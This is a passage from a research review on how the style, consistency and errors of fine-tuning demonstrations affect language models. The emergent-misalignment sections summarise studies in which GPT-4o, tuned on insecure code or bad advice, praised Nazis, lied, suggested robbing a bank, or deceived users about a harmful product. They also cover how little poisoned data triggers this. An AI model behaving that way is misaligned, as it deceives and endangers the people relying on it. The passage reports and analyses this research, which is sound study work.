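Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing style when they tuned one copy of a smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of their responses from 1 to 6, and the copy tuned on filtered answers scored about half a point higher. This difference can't be attributed to consistency, because the filters selected for quality as well as style. They kept only the top answer to a question, and only if its score from users was at least 10. They also removed short answers, and a model judge may prefer longer responses.

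A third copy, tuned on 2,000 wikiHow articles, did worse than the copy tuned on filtered Stack Exchange answers, although wikiHow articles follow a fairly standard format. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which were all "how to" questions. If they are right, a uniform style does not make up for a narrow range of prompts.

### Does tuning mainly teach style?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before tuning, and that tuning teaches it which format to use when responding to people. If so, demonstrations mostly teach style, and inconsistent style would be a serious fault.

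Later work supports a weaker version of this claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples with one tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics. The second model did far better at the task, so tuning had taught it more than how to talk to users. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) also argues that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

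*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge". It instead measures how long a program must be to get good performance from a model. A pretrained model can already perform strongly with the right program, but tuning makes the necessary program far shorter. On this account, tuning makes existing abilities much easier to use, which is more than a change of format but less than learning from scratch.

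### Same content, different form

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) tested style more directly, dividing it into two components. Linguistic form covers how an answer presents its content, including sentence structure, punctuation, layout and function words such as "the" and "however". Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the prompt. When asked for a sorting algorithm, for example, GPT-3.5 reliably suggested standard methods such as merge sort, while people also suggested unusual ones such as the notoriously slow Stooge sort.

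They measured surprisal mainly with perplexity, which is based on the average training loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Linguistic form was measured with statistics like those used to identify individual writers, such as the type-token ratio of function words. A dataset counts as consistent if these measures vary little from answer to answer.

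Li and colleagues started with 10,000 human answers to coding questions from Stack Exchange and the 1,000 LIMA examples. They told a chatbot to rewrite each answer without changing its meaning. The chatbot also answered each prompt from scratch, which made both form and content more predictable. To hold surprisal steady, the team dropped prompts where rewriting had changed the perplexity too much, leaving 944 coding prompts and 407 from LIMA. They repeated the process with three chatbots of different ability.

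They then tuned CodeLlama-7B on each version of the coding data and measured how often its first attempt at a program passed the tests, averaged over four programming languages. They also tuned Llama-3-8B on each version of the LIMA data and had a larger Llama 3 model compare the tuned model's responses with GPT-4's on 2,500 prompts from another collection, adjusting for response length. GPT-4 rated the correctness of a sample of the training answers.

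| Answers used for tuning | Code: correctness of answers | Code: pass rate (%) | LIMA: average perplexity | LIMA: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.70 | 26.56 | 4.42 | 1.93 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 3.70 | 29.82 | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 70B | 3.54 | 29.82 | 3.51 | 3.96 |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 13B | 2.68 | 26.61 | 3.10 | 3.77 |
| From scratch by GPT-3.5 | 3.45 | 31.00 | 2.51 | 5.67 |
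| From scratch by Llama 2 70B | 2.71 | 30.89 | 2.09 | 6.25 |
| From scratch by Llama 2 13B | 1.70 | 26.42 | 2.06 | 6.22 |

Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the training answers raised the tuned model's pass rate by about three percentage points and nearly doubled its win rate, although the model still lost to GPT-4 about 96% of the time. Training on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch worked even better. Li and colleagues conclude that, among answers of similar quality, consistent ones produce better models.

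A consistent style did not make up for poor answers to coding questions. The smallest chatbot, Llama 2 13B, wrote in a very uniform style but made many mistakes, and training on its answers worked no better than training on the human ones. Correctness ratings do not fully explain the results, however. Answers that Llama 2 70B wrote from scratch were rated almost the same as Llama 2 13B's rewrites, but training on them led to a pass rate four points higher.

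Li and colleagues also trained a program to pick out consistent examples from a large collection. It was trained to score model answers written from scratch above model rewrites, and rewrites above human answers, provided that each was good enough. The team used it to select from the 320,000 examples used to tune OLMo-7B, an open model. The win rate was 3.86% with the full set, 4.08% with 2,500 selected examples and 5.64% with 5,000. The program helped much less when a single model had written all the examples, as one would expect if it works by removing differences in style.

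### What else does rewriting change?

A rewritten answer is usually also more familiar to the model, meaning that the model already assigns it a higher probability. In the table, the win rate rises almost steadily as average perplexity falls. Li and colleagues emphasise how much perplexity varies within each dataset, but ranking the seven LIMA datasets by that variation gives exactly the same order as ranking them by average perplexity. We therefore can't tell from these results whether consistency or familiarity improved the model.

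Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, studied familiarity separately. They had GPT-4 answer 1,000 questions in each of three subjects and paraphrase its answers, then sorted the versions into a familiar set with low perplexity and an unfamiliar set with high perplexity. Mistral-7B got 30.3% of algebra problems right after training on the familiar set and 23.1% after training on the unfamiliar one. Across two answer-writing models, two tuned models and three subjects, the tuned models did better with the familiar set in all twelve comparisons, though one difference was only a tenth of a point. The same model wrote both sets in each comparison, so differences between writers cannot explain the gap. But Ren and colleagues did not check whether the unfamiliar paraphrases were also more varied.

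Jing, Fei and Lu (2025), in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, found something similar in models that answer questions about images. They had the language model inside each of two LLaVA systems rewrite 158,000 training conversations in its own style. The smaller system then improved on all 12 visual benchmarks, mostly by one or two points. GPT-4 had written all the original conversations, so the gain probably came more from the new style being familiar to the model than from greater consistency.

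Familiarity does not account for all of Li and colleagues' results. GPT-3.5's rewrites of the coding answers had almost the same average perplexity as the originals, 1.84 against 1.85, yet the pass rate rose. The selection program also generally beat picking the examples with the lowest perplexity. However, the team measured perplexity with Llama-3-8B rather than CodeLlama, the model they tuned on code. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an answer can have high perplexity even when the model would readily express the same meaning in other words.

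Rewriting changes the average style as well as the variation around it. In the coding data, the measured sentence length fell from 124 words to 46. CodeLlama may have learned more from shorter sentences, whether or not they were all alike.

A chatbot can correct mistakes or introduce new ones when it rewrites answers. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the coding answers, their average correctness didn't change and their helpfulness rating rose slightly, while rewriting by Llama 2 13B lowered both. Ren and colleagues had Mistral-7B rewrite human solutions in its own style. Only 24% of the rewritten algebra solutions and 74% of the rewritten solutions to easier mathematics problems passed a check of the final answer, and the researchers used only those rewrites for training. Training on the rewritten solutions to 240 algebra problems led to 19.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for the original solutions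 to the same problems.

Another problem with the win rates is the model used as judge. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* had GPT-4o compare two models' solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-4o preferred the solutions from the model tuned on LIMA, even though many were wrong and the other model was more accurate. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge was a Llama model, which may have preferred prose that resembled its own. The highest win rates came from training on answers by other Llama chatbots, and even answers from the error-prone Llama 2 13B led to a win rate three times that of the human answers.

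Pass rates avoid this problem because a program either passes its tests or does not. But the gain on code depended on the amount of data. When Li and colleagues used all 10,000 coding examples, the model tuned on human answers had a pass rate of 31.65% and the one tuned on GPT-3.5's rewrites had 31.66%, although the rewrites were far more uniform in form and surprisal. With ten attempts per problem, the rewrites still led by about two points. A model with enough examples may learn to recognise several styles and keep them apart, as the theory that models infer the writer from the text so far would predict. If so, mixed style would do the most harm in small datasets.

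With the smaller dataset, part of the gain on code may have come from the rewrites harming the model less than the human answers did. CodeLlama-7B's published pass rate on the Python problems is about 30% before tuning. Its pass rate was 23.5% after tuning on 944 human answers and 28.6% after tuning on the rewrites.

### An experiment on consistency alone

To isolate consistency, researchers could have one chatbot rewrite every human answer in four styles, such as brief prose, detailed prose, numbered steps and questions with answers. People would check that all four versions had the same content, and the team would choose styles with similar average perplexity for the model they planned to tune. They would then tune four models on one style each and a fifth on a mixture, drawing the style for each prompt at random. If $S_k$ is the score of the model tuned on style $k$, the cost of inconsistency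 is

$$\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}S_k-S_{\text{mixed}}.$$

The mixture contains each style equally often, so its answers would match the four uniform sets in average familiarity, correctness and quality. Comparing the mixture only with the best single style would be unfair, because the mixture also contains the worse ones. The scores should come from tests of code, checks of final answers and people who do not know which model they are judging. The team would also need to repeat the training at several dataset sizes, since the pass rates suggest that the effect shrinks with more data.

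Some experiments with model-written examples come close to testing this. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training on reasoning from several models gave worse results than training on the best single source, and suggests that conflicting styles caused this, but the weaker sources could equally be the reason. In *Hermes* (2026), a mixture of examples from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sonnet 5 did about as well as the same amount of text from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, even though Sonnet 5's examples were much worse for training. The mixture therefore did better than the average of its two sources, whereas it would have done worse if inconsistency did much harm.

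### What uniformity costs

Uniform answers can make a model's output less varied. If every answer about wine stains recommends salt, tuning doesn't teach the model to mention vinegar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures variety by the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. If writers recommend salt 70% of the time and vinegar 30%, this probability is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. For a model that recommends salt 90% of the time, it is 0.82, so the model's answers are less varied than the writers'. Tuning on a limited sample left some models with too little variety and others with too much, but more data always moved them towards the variety of the training answers. A developer who wants varied output therefore needs varied demonstrations.

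In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. One version lost 62% of the base model's diversity after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by two models. The other went through the same stage and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, after which its loss was 38%. The two datasets also differed in subject and format, so the number of sources may not fully explain the difference. Later training reduced both versions to a little over a third of the base model's diversity.

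Not all of this loss is harmful, since a model that stops making mistakes also produces fewer different answers. On one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the decline remained when they counted only correct answers. The loss is harder to judge in stories. A model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 stories contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9.

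Developers cannot restore all the variety by changing the demonstrations, because the chat format also reduces it. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked tuned models for random news headlines, with and without the markers that normally separate the user's text from the assistant's. Without the markers, the models wrote headlines about sport, health and politics; with them, the headlines were mostly about science. The difference remained even at a high sampling temperature.

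A single house style also suits some users better than others. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), three leading chatbots rewrote 300 personal stories. All three made the stories more formal, with fewer contractions and less use of "I". Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third but did not reverse them. The chatbots have been through many kinds of training, so demonstrations may not be the cause. Still, a developer who uses a chatbot to tidy up writers' demonstrations can expect a similar loss of voice.

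Uniform content may do more harm than uniform wording. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, chose training sets of equal size from a pool of correct solutions. Some sets had solutions with similar sequences of reasoning steps, and others had more varied solutions. After tuning, the models went through reinforcement learning, in which they attempted problems and learned from their successes. The models tuned on varied solutions then solved more problems. When one model had written every solution, the advantage was 3 to 6 percentage points on mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

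The probable reason is that this kind of learning needs both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance of a mixture is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is about 8% when $p$ is 1% and 57% when $p$ is 10%. A model that knows several methods is more likely to have some chance on a hard problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model tuned on varied solutions had a slightly lower average accuracy, but it had both correct and incorrect attempts on 55% of a sample of problems, compared with 47% for the model tuned on less varied solutions.

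*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) reports the same reversal. Examples from several models led to lower scores than examples from one model immediately after tuning, but higher scores after reinforcement learning. A developer who chose between the two sets before reinforcement learning would have picked the one that ended up scoring lower. However, the sources differed in more than variety, so this is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which selected examples from a single pool.

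### Stating the style in the prompt

A developer can keep several styles in the training data if each prompt specifies the style of its answer. Lin and colleagues at Baichuan warn that inconsistent styles may harm a model, so they added style descriptions to the prompts, such as a request for a brief, direct answer or a detailed, structured one. Answers in different styles then don't conflict, because they respond to different requests. Lin and colleagues report that this reduced conflicts and made the model better at switching styles, but they give no separate figures for the effect.

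For the two writers who open with "Certainly" 80% and 10% of the time, a model's average loss on the choice of opening is at least 0.99 bits if the prompt doesn't describe the style to expect. If it does, the minimum falls to 0.60 bits. The difference is the part of the writers' variation that the description explains.

Prompting alone may not be enough to give a model a particular style. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), fine-tuning on conversational answers made a model more conversational than prompting did. *PersonaFactory* (2026) generated training conversations with a description of the assistant's personality in the prompt. The style was clearly recognisable in the replies, which followed instructions as well as before. The description did not make replies fit the user better, so someone still has to choose the right style for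 each user.

The model also has to understand the descriptions. Chen and colleagues' shared models mostly failed to imitate a writer from a label, but a base model already understands the words in a phrase such as "two plain sentences, no list". Some training prompts should have no description and be paired with answers in the developer's default style, because most users will not ask for a particular style. A description should cover only matters of taste, so that a request for a brief answer does not lead the model to omit a medical warning.

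## How much do wrong answers damage a tuned model?

Demonstrations can be consistent in style and still contain many mistakes. To measure how much those mistakes damage a model, researchers usually introduce errors into a known share of good training data, then compare a model tuned on the altered data with one tuned on the original.

### Swapping good answers for bad ones

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion). Each model learned to label reviews as positive or negative, to answer questions about a passage, and to translate English into French. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples by flipping the label or by substituting the answer to another question or an unrelated French sentence, depending on the task. They tested every model on clean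 examples and always took its most probable output.

| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (word overlap with the right answer) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
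| | Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (overlap with a reference) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2 classified reviews little better than chance. Voting theory would lead us to expect a better result, because 60% of the labels were still right and the model always gave its most probable answer. But each review has only one label, so the correct majority exists only across similar reviews. A model that memorises individual examples can miss it. The paper cites earlier evidence that networks learn the general pattern first and memorise the bad labels later. If so, repeated passes over a flawed dataset are risky. OpenAI made sixteen passes when it tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations.

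The two larger models' translation scores fell very little. One possible reason is that unrelated French sentences have nothing in common, while every flipped label points to the same wrong answer. However, the three scores are on different scales, and GPT-2's translation score, which was already low, fell by almost two-thirds.

Some of the results are more likely to come from differences between training runs than from the wrong answers. Llama 2 answered questions much better when trained on 40% wrong answers than on 30%, and it labelled reviews better with 30% of the training labels flipped than with none. The paper describes repeated runs for only one condition in the table, Llama 2 on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped.

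The researchers also tested typing and grammar errors, which with one exception changed scores by less than three points and sometimes improved them. These errors were only in the inputs, such as the review or the passage, and the training loss covered only the outputs. The result therefore shows that a model can learn from prompts with typos, but not that sloppy demonstrations are harmless, because a model tuned on answers with typos would be learning to produce them.

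### Scattered and consistent mistakes

Mistakes that differ from writer to writer can cancel out when a model gives its most probable answer, but shared mistakes cannot. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch. Every maths problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the mistakes varied at random. In another, a single false rule produced all the mistakes for each type of problem. An 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random mistakes and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

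Part of this gap is simple arithmetic. If the correct solution has half the probability and twelve different mistakes share the other half, each mistake has only about 4%. To find out whether the models favoured the truth beyond this, Krestnikov added up the probability of every mistake that could have occurred in a problem:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

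A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% with random mistakes and 48.8% with consistent ones. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, scored between 54% and 57% with random mistakes and about 50% with consistent ones. Training therefore favoured the truth slightly over random mistakes but hardly ever over consistent ones. The exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a solution, where the score was 55.6%. Three smaller models showed no preference for the truth even over random mistakes, though the measure is biased against small models because they assign probability to strings that never occur.

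Krestnikov also tried mistakes that looked varied but depended on a digit in the problem. The correct solution's share fell to about 44%, although it remained more probable than the specific wrong solution in the data. Writers' mistakes can also be predictable from the prompt. For example, someone might answer most medical questions correctly but always misstate how drugs interact.

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly models filter it out. Krestnikov withdrew the claim after finding that the original test, which compared the correct solution with just one mistake, gave models higher scores whenever mistakes took many forms. The models in these experiments started with no knowledge. A base model already knows many of the right answers when fine-tuning begins, which should protect it more from wrong answers.

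### Is there a safe share of wrong answers?

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested how much bad data a capable model can tolerate. Two of them work for Invisible Technologies, a company that sells training data. They tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong. An AI judge then graded the tuned models' answers to new questions.

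The paper contradicts itself on how much damage wrong answers do. Its results section calls the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers insignificant. Its abstract says that the same proportion dramatically lowers performance in the subject concerned but does not make the model harmful. Its conclusion says that 10% is enough to dramatically reduce both performance and safety.

The table below uses figures from the appendix to show the share of answers that the judge rated poor or dangerous, for models tuned on obviously wrong answers.

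| Wrong answers in the training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without tuning) | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

By this measure, the results section is right. Making up to 25% of the training answers wrong made almost no difference. However, each figure rests on about 100 questions, and a model that gave no bad answers in that sample could still have a true rate of up to 3%. Even when half the training answers were wrong, only about one in ten of the model's answers was bad. When more than half were wrong, bad answers became much more common in every subject. This pattern makes sense for a model that had learned the right answers before tuning and always gave its most probable answer.

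The share of answers that the judge rated excellent seems to support the paper's conclusion instead. For GPT-4o's finance answers, it fell from 89% before tuning to 16% after tuning on data with 10% obvious errors. But it was 17% when half the training answers were wrong, so the number of errors cannot explain the drop. The cause may be that the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. Ouyang, T and Jin could have checked this by tuning a model on entirely correct answers, but they used the untuned model as their 100% correct case.

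The paper's tables also contain mistakes. Several models that gave no bad answers are listed with an alignment score of 0%, and the table of harmful behaviour for health repeats the finance figures exactly. The paper is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can withstand some scattered bad answers in a narrow subject, but it does not establish 10%, or any other figure, as a general limit.

### Emergent misalignment

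Wrong answers can also change how a model behaves in subjects the training data never mentioned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

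Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, cars, maths and science (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Training on the correct answers did not have this effect.

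To find the cause, Wang and colleagues looked inside the model for patterns of activity that had become stronger after training. One of these patterns was normally most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the tuned models misbehave less.

Their explanation is that a base model learns to write as many kinds of people, including malicious ones. If every demonstration gives bad advice, the model can lower its loss by becoming more like a character who would give it. Such a character also does other bad things, so the model does too. A model similarly infers from the start of an answer which writer it is imitating, but here training shifts it towards one type of writer for every prompt.

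Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned behaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure. The pattern linked to dubious characters became noticeably more active with only 5% incorrect answers, a level at which the behaviour tests still detected no misalignment.

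### Why the thresholds disagree

Other researchers report much lower thresholds. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary instruction data mixed with bad medical advice, then tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for instance by telling a customer that a harmful product was safe. With 1% bad advice, tuning lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B by 25% and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 8%.

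Their thresholds for a second test, of deception, are less convincing because chance could account for much of the change in deception rates. They report that Qwen became clearly more deceptive with 2% bad advice and that Llama needed about 30%. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% with ordinary data (34 of 180 responses) to 22.8% (41 of 180). Llama's rose from 25.7% to 30.6% with 30% bad advice, but was only 26.7% with 50%.

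The number of bad examples may matter as much as their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tuned the open model OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the advice (295 examples) and nothing else had about the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, by contrast, correct answers counteracted the bad ones.

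Which examples are wrong also matters. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the change that training on it would make to the model with the changes that make misaligned answers more likely. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the examples they selected. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points, and removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost 10. Removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the examples that looked worst were not always the most damaging. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model may not suit another.

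Coherence seems to be another factor. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some of them ordinary data with 10%, 25% or 50% bad examples added, and tested for 16 kinds of misbehaviour. They also built a system to predict the results from the data. An AI model rated how coherently each dataset pushed towards a behaviour, as opposed to containing scattered noise, and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general. Using these ratings and two simpler measures, the system ranked a case where misbehaviour emerged above one where it did not about 80% of the time. The breadth rating contributed most to these predictions, so a shared tendency in the data was more informative than the presence of faults alone.

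Finally, if a model tuned on wrong answers gives a few odd responses, the wrong answers didn't necessarily cause them, because any unusual training data might have the same effect. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, one set about aesthetics and the other about bodily waste. A judge classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. Studies that report rates of a few per cent after training on wrong answers therefore need a comparison of this kind.

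### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Most demonstration sets contain far more good answers than bad, and Dubiński and colleagues found that the good answers can hide the damage done by the bad ones. They tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

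The effect was larger for code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to format each answer as Python code. Models trained with only 5% insecure code also gave misaligned answers under this instruction. On some questions the rate rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased, which is another reason to distrust a single threshold.

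Later training on good answers can reduce the damage but may not remove it completely. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 200 correct examples almost eliminated misaligned behaviour in a model that had been trained on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models still misbehaved in response to coding cues after training on 10,000 good conversations.

A model can also pass a general test of safety or accuracy while still giving the specific bad advice it learned. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), researchers blended the changes that tuning had made to four misaligned models with changes learned from harmless data, and the general misbehaviour faded before the narrow bad behaviour did. If one writer's errors all concern drug interactions, a developer should therefore test the model on drug interactions, with prompts that resemble that writer's.

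### Obvious and subtle errors

Wang and colleagues trained models on obviously wrong answers, which might tell someone never to see a doctor, and on subtly wrong ones, which have more technical detail and a less conspicuous fault. The subtle errors caused slightly more misaligned behaviour on average. This may partly reflect how the researchers counted misalignment, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the graders classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

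The other results are mixed on whether subtle errors do more damage than obvious or severe ones. In Ouyang, T and Jin's study, when 90% of the finance training data contained subtle errors, the tuned model gave harmful answers outside finance 38.9% of the time, compared with 22.5% for obvious errors. At 75%, subtle errors led to fewer harmful answers than obvious ones (5.0% compared with 9.5%). Legal advice showed the same reversal. Hu and colleagues found that subtle faults in code led to more deception than severe ones, but that severe faults were worse in maths and medicine.

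Subtle errors appeared to do less damage than obvious ones to answers within the subject. When 75% of the training answers contained errors, the AI judge rated 6% of the model's finance answers dangerous if those errors were subtle and 52% if they were obvious. However, an AI judge is more likely to miss a subtle error in the model's output. The evidence does not show that either kind is worse for the model in general, but subtle errors are the greater practical problem because reviewers will miss more of them in the training data.

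### When a true answer does harm

Even an entirely correct demonstration can teach a model to make things up when the writer has knowledge the model lacks.

Suppose a local historian answers the prompt "When was the village church finished?" with the correct year, which the base model has never seen. Before tuning, the model gives a 60% probability to saying it isn't sure and divides the other 40% equally among 100 plausible years. The correct year therefore gets 0.4%, for a loss of about 5.5. If the model stops saying it isn't sure and gives each year 1%, the loss falls to about 4.6. The model now matches the demonstration better but has learned nothing about the church. Asked about a different church, it will always name a year and will usually be wrong.

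With enough passes over the data, the model may also memorise the year. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training examples containing facts the model did not already know, then tested it on short factual questions without access to sources. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose in proportion. This suggests that stopping training early would limit the harm, because the model would have learned most of the familiar examples and few of the unfamiliar ones.

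*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two later studies of how this happens. One found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its training data. The other found that names learned as new answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper also notes that most earlier tests used short questions and mixed several kinds of knowledge, so they are a limited guide to long demonstrations.

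If models copy the way their training data handled unfamiliar questions, demonstrations that admit ignorance should help. But whether a demonstration should admit ignorance depends on what the model knows, which the writer cannot see. A developer could ask the base model the same question several times. If it never gets the answer right, the developer could put the writer's source in the prompt, just as a pharmacy's model could be given the stock list, or change the answer to admit uncertainty.

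Another approach is to train mainly on what the model already knows. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which tuning on facts the model would probably get right led to better test accuracy than tuning on everything. Such examples can still be useful because they teach the model to use its knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that post-training reduces some errors that the base model picked up from its data, such as common misconceptions.

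This complicates the case for specialist writers. Developers hire them partly for knowledge the model lacks, so the most expensive demonstrations may also be the most likely to train it to make confident claims without support. Specialists can avoid this problem by showing how to reason from a source in the prompt instead of recalling obscure facts from memory.

### Mistakes that people actually make

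In almost all of the experiments in this section, researchers created the errors deliberately, by swapping answers at random, applying false rules, or having a chatbot write bad advice. Only one, in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper, used mistakes that people had made in the normal course of writing.

Researchers tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure functions from real software and on about 5,000 poor human answers to maths questions. A third set contained 1,876 questions and answers with other faults, such as references to a missing graph. For comparison, they used secure functions, good maths answers and ordinary questions.

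The mistakes had a small, inconsistent effect. Some tuned models gave misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent, as did models tuned on good human answers. One model trained on harmless Python code suggested urinating on the lawn to keep a neighbour off it. When Wang and colleagues set a limit on incoherence, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. The internal pattern linked to dubious characters also showed little activity.

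When GPT-4o minimally reworded some of the human answers, models tuned on the new versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. This suggests that unfamiliar wording caused much of both problems, which fits the evidence that models learn better from answers in a familiar style. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably not emergent misalignment, but they do not rule out that human mistakes could cause it.

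Honest mistakes may be less dangerous than deliberately bad advice. A human writer who confuses two drugs is usually trying to help and gets most other answers right, whereas a chatbot told to give bad advice produces thousands of answers that a malicious person might have written. The apparent motive seems to matter, because in Betley and colleagues' original experiments, insecure code did not cause broad misbehaviour when the prompts said it was for teaching. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on such data could still misbehave when a test prompt resembled the training prompts.

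For ordinary accuracy, artificial errors may instead understate the problem. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a study in which random label errors did little harm to the language model BERT, but realistic errors, which depended on the content of each example, made it much worse. People make more mistakes on difficult or confusing items, so their errors are less likely to cancel out. LIMA's comparison of filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers used real human writing but did not isolate the effect of mistakes.

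Companies that commission demonstrations could run a better experiment with records they may already have. When a reviewer corrects a factual error, the company can keep both versions of the answer. It could then tune one model on the originals, another on the corrected versions, and others on mixtures, leaving the prompts and most of the wording unchanged. Tests should cover the subjects where the mistakes occurred as well as general behaviour. The company would then have a direct estimate of how much its own writers' mistakes damage a model, which no published threshold can provide.

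## How well do review, audits and rewriting catch bad demonstrations?

Companies pay reviewers to catch writers' mistakes before training. Many developers describe these checks, but few report how many demonstrations were bad before or after review. Most evidence on how well review works therefore comes from related projects, such as tests for AI models, and from simple arithmetic.

### One answer's route through review

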